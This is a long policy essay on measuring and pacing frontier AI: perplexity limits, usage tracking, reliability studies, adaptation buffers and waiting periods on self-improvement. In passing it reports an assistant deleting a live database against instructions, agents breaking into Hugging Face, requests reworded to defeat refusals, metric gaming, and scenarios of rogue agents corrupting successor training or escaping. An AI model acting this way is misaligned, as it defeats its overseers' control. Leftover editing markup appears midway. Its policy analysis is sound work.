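Late in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about how to measure the frontier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, opened the discussion on 22 November with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

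A language model reads text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, the typical probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

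OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

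As a measure of the frontier, perplexity has the advantage of not depending on a tester's skill at prompting, since anyone who runs the same model on the same text gets the same number. It also reflects better training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. A METR employee, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), prefers it to computing power for this reason.

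But perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss curve and replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

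Faisal's best evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. He reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.90 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. The scores come from a competitor's version of the index, but OpenAI's own curve supports the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

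Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. A single token can change perplexity sharply. In the four-token example, if the first model had given the last token a probability of one in a million instead of 1/4, its perplexity would have risen from 4 to about 89. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to tell from ordinary design choices.

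凤凰网科技 also reports that Kaplan worries a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the cap could make models less safe even while slowing one kind of progress.

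Larsen and colleagues list four problems that Pachocki himself acknowledged: the difficulty of comparing laboratories, the lack of a link to tests that anyone can act on, progress outside pretraining, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. They add that developers would keep discovering better methods while the limit held. A company could then use all of these methods at once if it broke the limit or the limit was lifted, and anyone who stole them could use them sooner. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party administered it, because companies could add further limits later.

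Perplexity seems useful as one signal among several, but a poor trigger on its own. A regulator worried about pathogens or hacking needs to know whether a model can help with those things, and can't learn that from a loss of 0.76. According to Faisal, Kaplan would also track a score for the finished model's general ability, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

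In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The first of these measures deployed capability, with the developer's own staff as the users. Someone who fears recursive self-improvement needs these figures, because a model that could do a researcher's job speeds up research only if the company uses it that way.

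Outsiders would still need a way to check the results. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Anthropic plans to host independent evaluators and give them access similar to what its internal risk teams have. Without such access, a government that based its rules on the most advanced demonstrations would depend on developers to report them.

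## The case for tracking what is used in practice

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should look mainly at how people use AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's benefits and risks to come far more from its use than from its development. If they are right, a laboratory result matters little until people rely on a product built on it, and governments have time to act before then.

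### From methods to adaptation

In slides based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides AI's progress into four stages: methods, applications, early adoption and adaptation. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from legal work. A developer trains a better language model, a company uses it to improve a legal research tool, and someone has to persuade law firms to use the tool. Adaptation would come later, for instance if firms no longer needed junior lawyers for research and had to find another way to train them.

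Methods can improve suddenly, but each later stage has its own limits on speed. The consequences of mistakes often limit how fast applications can develop. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because safety concerns limited what developers could attempt in each round.

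Adoption is slow where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Adapting to a new technology can take even longer than adopting it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line.

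Narayanan and Kapoor measure adoption by how much people use a technology, so ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users do not by themselves refute this account. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week has hardly changed how they live or work. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts much of what they write about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but rejects the word "normal" because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Both sides could be right, since electricity spread slowly and still changed nearly everything. For a regulator choosing when to act, the speed of adoption matters more than whether AI is called normal.

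### What the bar exam measures

GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this weak evidence about legal work, because the exam gives a lot of weight to legal knowledge, which language models recall well, and little to skills that are hard to test in a standard format. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to score because it has clear right answers, but automating the preparation of court filings, which has no single right answer, would change the profession far more. They argue that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

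They would instead build the product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why. Epic, a hospital software company, found the tool accurate in its own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool relied partly on doctors' own diagnoses, which would not exist yet when a hospital needed a prediction.

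This criticism has less force against the most striking recent demonstrations. Proving theorems, as in the Navier–Stokes problem, is what mathematicians do in their work, unlike answering exam questions. The usual difficulty with such demonstrations is knowing how much help the system had. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so outsiders could not tell whether the agents had copied existing software. The five still see value in long, realistic trials like this one, provided that independent evaluators run them properly.

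### Capability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system can often do a task long before anyone can depend on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap directly. It divides reliability into consistency from one run to the next, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong) and safety (how bad the failures are).

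They measure how consistent outcomes are by running each task five times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average the results across tasks. An agent with a 30% chance of success on every task would score 0.16 given enough runs of each task, while one that always solves the same three tasks in ten and fails the rest would score 1.

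Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on simulated airline customer service and barely any on open-ended research tasks. Many models did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task. Recent models did estimate their own accuracy more realistically and break fewer rules than earlier ones. The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, so a better scaffold might have produced steadier results.

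Later models have a similar weakness on much simpler questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. Independent errors would produce most of this drop, since four tries at 97% would all succeed only about 89% of the time. The drop is still a problem for a business that needs every answer to be right.

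Reliability matters more when no one checks a system's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Companies therefore have a reason to delay deploying such agents, which supports the claim that adoption will be slow, but some deploy them anyway. An AI assistant from Replit, a coding company, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A policy based only on peak performance would miss this kind of harm, because it results from a system's failures.

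### Crash tests and safety tests

Some evaluation researchers argue that safety test results place no firm limit on how a model will behave after release. This argument doesn't depend on how fast people adopt AI.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares tests of language models with car crash tests. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to withstand one at any lower speed. They can infer this because they know from physics which factors affect the result, such as the car's speed, acceleration and construction. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request determine a language model's answer. If a model refuses one dangerous request, a tester can't be sure it will refuse the same request in slightly different words.

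To test how much wording matters, the researchers took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, keeping the harmful content but changing the formatting or the instructions around it. They gave every version to 11 open-weight models, and another model judged the 35,200 answers. Safety scores varied across the wordings by at least 5% for most models and by as much as 20% for one, Mixtral 8x7B. In some cases, changing a request from lower to upper case turned a refusal into detailed instructions.

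The models were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the leading systems. A careful tester could also try twenty wordings and report the worst result. Situations that no tester thought of are a deeper problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) points out that any empirical safety test relies on the assumption that its inputs are similar enough to those the system will meet in use. Even a good match may not last. For example, if drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and start driving more aggressively around them, an earlier safety assessment may no longer hold.

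Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks. They propose mandatory human oversight and audits of what the system produces in real work for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, and warnings on lower-risk products. Their evidence supports continued checks after release, but it doesn't show that tests before release are useless, since a failed test still reveals a real fault. Models' sensitivity to wording also helps attackers, who can keep rephrasing a request until the model answers.

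### Why they favour resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes preparing for harm, such as by protecting hospital computers before anyone attacks them, and limiting the damage if an attack succeeds.

One of their reasons is that a model often has no way to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A criminal might use AI to collect personal details from social media and then write a persuasive email to a company's employee. Each step could equally be part of an honest marketing campaign, and only the criminal knows how the steps will be combined. A model that refused all such requests would also turn away honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defenses, and they work whether or not the sender used AI.

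Supporters of tracking what is used in practice also object to relying on a single point of control. If safety depends on keeping strong models in a few hands, one leak of a model's weights or one cheaper training method can defeat the whole policy. Defences spread across banks, laboratories and software companies would remain in place after such a failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's last reason is that no one has a sound estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which is needed to argue that the danger is likely enough to justify a precaution. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be correct, such as research on risks, early-warning systems,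 protection for whistleblowers and better security tools for defenders. This is a sensible rule for choosing among measures like these, but it gives little guidance if they turn out to be inadequate.

Some of their recommendations also fail this test. They favour more competition, including through open-weight releases, and acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still called resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and announced a research organisation, STABL, that will work on it.

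### Extraordinary interventions

Derek Thompson's suggestion that AI might justify extraordinary government action drew a reply from Kapoor and Narayanan. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in May 2026 as *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen.
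- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of the three marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary government testing of new models low on this scale and consider export controls on chips modest. A licensing system that let the government decide which models companies could release would rank much higher.

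They doubt that even strict controls would keep dangerous abilities away from attackers for long. Nuclear nonproliferation has been somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that the techniques are widely known. They estimate that the models available to the public are "at most a few months" behind the best ones. To maintain that gap, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and then paid access to capable ones, with further restrictions as AI improved. One of their cautionary examples is the American government's attempt to control encryption software, which it eventually abandoned.

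The argument depends heavily on that estimate. If the gap is a few months, access limits can at best give defenders a head start, which Kapoor and Narayanan agree is useful. If it were several years, a restriction could leave enough time to repair a lot of vulnerable software. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience is hard to put into practice, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government does not have a reputation for doing these things well. Restricting a handful of AI companies is much easier, which partly explains its appeal.

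### Attackers do not wait for adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the same essay that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy it, test it, train its staff and satisfy its regulators, but a criminal can skip these steps.

The adoption argument therefore works well only for harms that can't happen until an organisation puts AI into use, such as job losses, unfair lending decisions and medical errors. It doesn't show that cyberattacks or biological weapons will arrive slowly. For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan's argument depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

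Slow adoption can make misuse worse. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which Kapoor and Narayanan name as systems at real risk, may take years to adopt AI tools that would help them find and fix their security flaws. Low AI use in hospitals would then be reassuring about AI's medical errors but worrying about the hospitals' security.

They are more optimistic about cyberattacks in the longer run because earlier tools helped defenders. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited because they had the same tools as attackers and better access to their own systems. During the transition, though, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. In biology, an attacker still has to get materials and equipment and learn practical skills, so a government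 can intervene at each step, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Demonstrations still matter to regulators, because anyone deciding which defences to build first needs to know what the best models can do.

### Late evidence

The most serious objection to tracking use is that the evidence comes after the harm. For many harms this is tolerable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when a vehicle fails, it is usually easy to connect the injury to the product, so the company's reputation suffers at once and regulators can respond. But evidence from use can also be inconclusive. They note that social media companies have used recommendation algorithms for years, and researchers still disagree about what harm the algorithms have done.

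Incident reporting is meant to shorten the delay. It is already a legal duty for developers in California and soon will be in New York. Researchers also use the AI Incident Database, which covers a wider range of events and draws on news reports. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it valuable but warn that it includes only what journalists found newsworthy. They want governments to require reports of adverse events. Even complete reports would give only the number of failures, so a regulator would also have to know how much people use a system to calculate how often it fails.

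Another objection is that companies hold most of the information about how their systems are used. A developer that runs its own service can examine its customers' requests, but outsiders see only what it publishes. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. A government could require companies to share usage data with vetted researchers, but this would raise privacy problems and would still not cover models that people download and run themselves.

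Governments have made more progress on testing AI systems before release than on monitoring them afterwards. Eleven jurisdictions have followed Britain and the United States in setting up AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and in June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for testing frontier models. The OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends evaluating AI systems throughout their lives, since results in a test environment often fail to predict performance in the real world. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework already supports this approach, but the evaluations still have to be developed.

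### Models without a public

A staged release can provide some evidence of how a model is used before the public has it. When Anthropic found that its Mythos model could detect severe flaws in every major web browser and operating system, it started Project Glasswing, which gave several organisations early access so that they could start securing their own systems. Anthropic promised to share what it learned. These organisations had a reason to use the model well, so the results are better evidence about defence than about how a careless customer or a criminal would use the model.

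A staged release also doesn't address incidents that happen before it begins, such as the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. In July, Narayanan (2026) had already qualified the whole framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defending it "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

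Kapoor and Narayanan still regard the incidents mainly as security failures. They argue that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They are also somewhat reassured by how the incidents came to light, because the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from able to cause serious harm. But more capable agents might leave fewer traces. A policy based on practice would therefore have to count a developer's own experiments as use and require records that someone outside the company can inspect.

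## The case for setting policy by the gap itself

Capabilities that only the best model has today will eventually be available to many people. Some writers therefore think policy should start from the gap between when a capability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available, rather than from the first demonstration or from ordinary use. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wants governments to use that time to prepare. Others would measure the gap separately for each kind of attacker, or pass a law to keep part of it short.

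### Why an old capability gets cheaper

Toner was responding to the nonproliferation plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. She agrees with them that advanced AI could help terrorists attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and that a single successful attack could be catastrophic. But she thinks that trying to prevent the spread of such abilities indefinitely would fail and would greatly restrict people's freedom.

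Her argument depends on the difference between a frontier target, which moves with the most advanced systems, and a fixed-capability target, which stays at one level of ability. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so few organisations can afford it and a regulator can keep track of them. The first model to reach a fixed level may also be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, so a regulator has more and more people to watch.

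The cost falls as researchers find training methods that need fewer operations and chip makers sell more computing power for the same money. Suppose, with invented figures, that better methods halve the number of operations each year and the price of each operation falls by 30%. The cost then falls to 35% of the previous year's (0.5 × 0.7), and a capability that first cost $100 million costs about $1.5 million after four years. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that has the capability, other people don't have to train their own and pay only to run it. Toner's rule of thumb is that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

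People can also get better performance from a model that is already in circulation. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They add that a scaffold, unlike a company's private model, spreads freely once people know how to build it.

Toner compares the problem to an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year. Chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement. They are a much more realistic way to limit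 who can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips in a leading training cluster, which is a frontier target.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner instead proposes treating the time before a dangerous capability spreads as an adaptation buffer, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her suggestions include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models into widely used defensive software, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as a sketch, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Several of these measures don't involve AI and would also help against attackers who don't use it.

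An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters when hospitals start work on defences. Suppose a developer demonstrates a new hacking capability in month 0, the capability becomes widely available in month 8, and the defences take 12 months to put in place. If hospitals start at the demonstration, they finish in month 12 and are unprotected for the 4 months after the capability becomes widely available. If they start in month 8, they finish in month 20 and are unprotected for 12 months. If they act on a forecast and start 6 months before the demonstration, they finish in month 6, with 2 months to spare.

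The margin is the date of wide availability, minus the date when work starts, minus the time the work takes. Starting at the demonstration gives 8 − 0 − 12, or −4 months. The hospitals could make up those 4 months by starting earlier or working faster, or a government could delay wide availability. Toner supports limited delays, such as companies keeping their newest models private for a time before anyone releases an open equivalent. She also wants better forecasts of specific capabilities. She thinks the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help.

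Forecasts can be wrong about timing. If the capability in the example arrives 3 months sooner than the forecasters expected, the 2 months to spare become a 1-month shortfall. If it never arrives, the hospitals will have paid for defences earlier than they needed to, though better hospital security is rarely wasted. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is most promising for improvements from extra computation, which follow fairly regular patterns, and harder for new scaffolds.

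Secrecy shortens the buffer too, because defenders can't respond to a demonstration they haven't heard about. If the developer kept its model secret for 3 months, hospitals that started at the announcement would be 7 months short. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that public models are at most a few months behind the best ones, many real buffers are shorter than the 8 months in the example.

A shortfall isn't always disastrous. Hospitals would finish at different times, so many might have good protection by month 8 even if the last ones took until month 12. That would greatly reduce the harm from ordinary cybercrime. Partial protection would be less reassuring against a pathogen, since one successful attack in those 4 months could cause an epidemic.

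Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not be enough, because the buffer may be too short or the work too difficult. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. Very fast progress could also bring several new threats at once, along with economic and political turmoil. She still thinks making the most of each buffer is a better use of effort than restricting access.

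Her argument also covers only misuse. People have a lot of experience adapting to tools that criminals can use, but none living with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less hopeful about adapting to a loss of control. An adaptation buffer may not exist in that case, because a developer can lose control of a model before anyone outside the company has it.

### What a particular actor can get

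The hospital example used one date for wide availability, but a capability reaches different people at different times. A state agency might have it in month 2, a criminal group in month 8 and an untrained person in month 20, so defenders have a different buffer against each.

The narrower evaluations that Goemans and colleagues describe take such differences into account. They estimate what a given actor could elicit from a model, rather than the model's absolute ceiling, an "increasingly elusive target". A tester can at least try to do this because the evaluation assumes a fixed budget and deadline.

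What people can add depends on who they are. Almost anyone can buy some extra computation. Building a good scaffold takes more skill. Goemans and colleagues mention a complex one that a Chinese state-sponsored group built with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. Those with classified data or knowledge of undisclosed software flaws are mostly governments.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* offers a way to describe these actors. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington think tank, wrote it after the Hugging Face break-in. He pictures each harmful outcome as a gate that an actor has to climb a ladder to reach. The rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment, access and whatever else the outcome requires. Every actor starts with some of these rungs and AI may supply others, so the actor's distance to harm is the set of rungs still missing.

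CSIS reports that researchers recently used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that kill bacteria, made and tested nearly 300, and obtained 16 viable viruses. They needed specially adapted models, DNA synthesis, extensive laboratory screening and their own expertise. A novice with the same models would still lack most of these, but a well-equipped laboratory might already have them all.

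An evaluator using the scheme would specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what the actor already has and which obstacle the model removes. The evaluator would then measure how much the model changes speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and record the obstacles that remain. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

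The example test below applies the scheme to one outcome, making a hospital's patient records unavailable for 24 hours. The target is a mock hospital on a closed network, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Novice | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already has | A laptop, no training in hacking | Five experienced hackers and their usual tools | Fifty specialists and undisclosed software flaws |
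| Model | Paid public service with safeguards on | Open-weight model that the group has retrained | Any model it can buy, download or steal |
| Budget and time | $200, two weeks | $50,000, three months | $5 million, one year |
| Comparison | Similar novices with a search engine | A similar team without the model | A similar team without the model |
| Main measure | Share who succeed | Working days per hospital | Time before defenders notice |
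| Remaining obstacle | Recognising and fixing mistakes | Finding enough skilled people | Risk of retaliation |

Suppose that no novice succeeds with or without the model, the criminals' time per hospital falls from 20 working days to 5, and the state team does equally well either way. The model would then add risk mainly through the criminals, who could attack four times as many hospitals with the same staff. Stricter safeguards on the public service would do little to reduce this risk, because the criminals run their own copy of an open-weight model. Helping hospitals repair their software and back up their records would do more. The evaluator should also give the hospital's security staff the same model, since the scheme includes measuring whether defenders benefit.

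If 40 novices take part and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, because a rate that high would produce no successes in 40 attempts about one time in twenty. If thousands of novices tried, a 7% success rate would be a serious problem.

The state column is the hardest to test. No company can recruit a hostile intelligence service as testers, so it would have to rely on its own government's specialists and hope that they are similar enough. Goemans and colleagues recommend such partnerships but warn that the results are hard to generalise because each government has different assets. Even with a well-defined actor, a developer may miss some of what users will elicit, so Goemans and colleagues want developers to retest released models when someone finds a better elicitation technique. They also want governments to examine the companies that make models, the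 systems that others build on them and the cloud services that run them, as well as the models themselves.

One objection is that the model still matters most, since Big Sleep and other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can do dangerous things as widely available models improve, even if only the best models can do the hardest things. The specimen test would detect this change, which a test of the best model alone would miss.

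### A waiting period for new models

The specimen test does not include the developer, or a model acting on its own inside the company, among its actors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule for these cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called on the industry to slow AI improvement so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

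text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
- The first sentence is split because its two halves make separate points.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies already use models to write code for filtering training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human involvement or understanding. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal for drawing a line between the two. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

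This is a frontier target. It also avoids setting an exact limit on self-improvement, although someone would still have to decide when a new model is "significantly" more capable and what counts as using it to improve another.

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version and has said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. He assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off, which he considers optimistic, and the waits would then total only 84 days.

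Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has modelled the effects. His median estimate is that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. These figures are very uncertain, and the first estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He thinks even the 14-day wait is worth having, partly as practice, but he would make the legal period longer.

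Such delays are modest, so much of the value of a waiting period depends on what people do during it. Safety researchers could study the new model before it helped to design another. But if only the developer's staff could study it, everyone else would still have to trust the company's account of the results.

### Public release during the wait

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, likes Amodei's idea but would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Counting from release makes the wait longer. If a company took 60 days after training to prepare a release, a 90-day version of Amodei's rule would allow research use 90 days after training, while Patel's would allow it only after 150 days.

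A week earlier, Brinton had proposed in *If it's not safe for the public* that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. He accepts that this would not slow progress enough on its own, but thinks it would make progress more visible and ease the race between companies.

Patel, a podcast host, argues mainly that using a model to build its successor is more dangerous than releasing it to the public. Some people say that the best internal models are too dangerous to release, because a persistent user might get past the safeguards and the company's monitors might not notice. Patel replies that if a company can't trust its safeguards and monitors with the public, it has even less reason to trust them while the model builds its successor. A rogue group of agents in the data centre could corrupt the next model's training data, or leave that model a way to escape from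 its test environment. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the principle as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, which is another reason for a rule. When progress speeds up, a three-month delay means a larger difference in ability. Releasing a model also takes work that doesn't advance AI research, such as building filters and interfaces, dealing with lawyers and cloud providers, and teaching the model to make slides. A company racing towards superintelligence may decide that a few more months of sales are not worth the distraction. It may also fear that the government will intervene if each release threatens another group of workers. Under Patel's rule, a company that stopped releasing models would also have to stop using new ones for research.

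He expects this to let developers learn how a model behaves with the public and correct its faults before it influences the next model. Voters and governments would see what AI can do, and the leading company would find it harder to concentrate power by keeping its best models to itself.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues for keeping the gap small because of how AI might take over. A system powerful enough to do so would have got its goals from the earlier systems that helped to build it. If those systems had the wrong goals, a safety check just before the final one's public release would probably come too late. The essay therefore warns against rules that delay release without slowing development or internal use, such as SB 53's requirement for a transparency report. The report may still be worth the delay, but the delay is a real drawback that legislators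 could overlook.

Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards before releasing a model. The public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to catch up. Under his rule, Anthropic could use its Mythos model for AI research only if the public also had Fable.

### Misuse, and models that are safe in one setting

Releasing a model can shorten the adaptation buffer. In the hospital example, the capability became widely available in month 8. If the developer had released its model in month 3 and criminals had quickly got past the safeguards, hospitals that started work when the capability was demonstrated would have had a shortfall of 9 months instead of 4.

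*Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the near term. It considers the effect over the following few years unclear and the long-term effect probably bad, because society would have less experience with each new level of ability and would face larger jumps. This reasoning works better for hacking, where release lets many different defenders use the model, than for pathogens. Attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology, though making a model refuse dangerous requests also harms defenders less there than in hacking. A staged release, as in Project Glasswing, would give selected defenders a head start, but it would not meet Patel's condition that the model be released to the public.

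Another objection is to Patel's claim that the problems of making a model safe for the public are a subset of those of making it safe to build a successor. A model that faithfully does whatever its user asks might be safe for a few dozen vetted researchers to use on a closed network, but it would be dangerous to release because some members of the public would ask for help with crimes. CSIS likewise notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned. A company could reasonably keep such a model internal, even during the waiting period.

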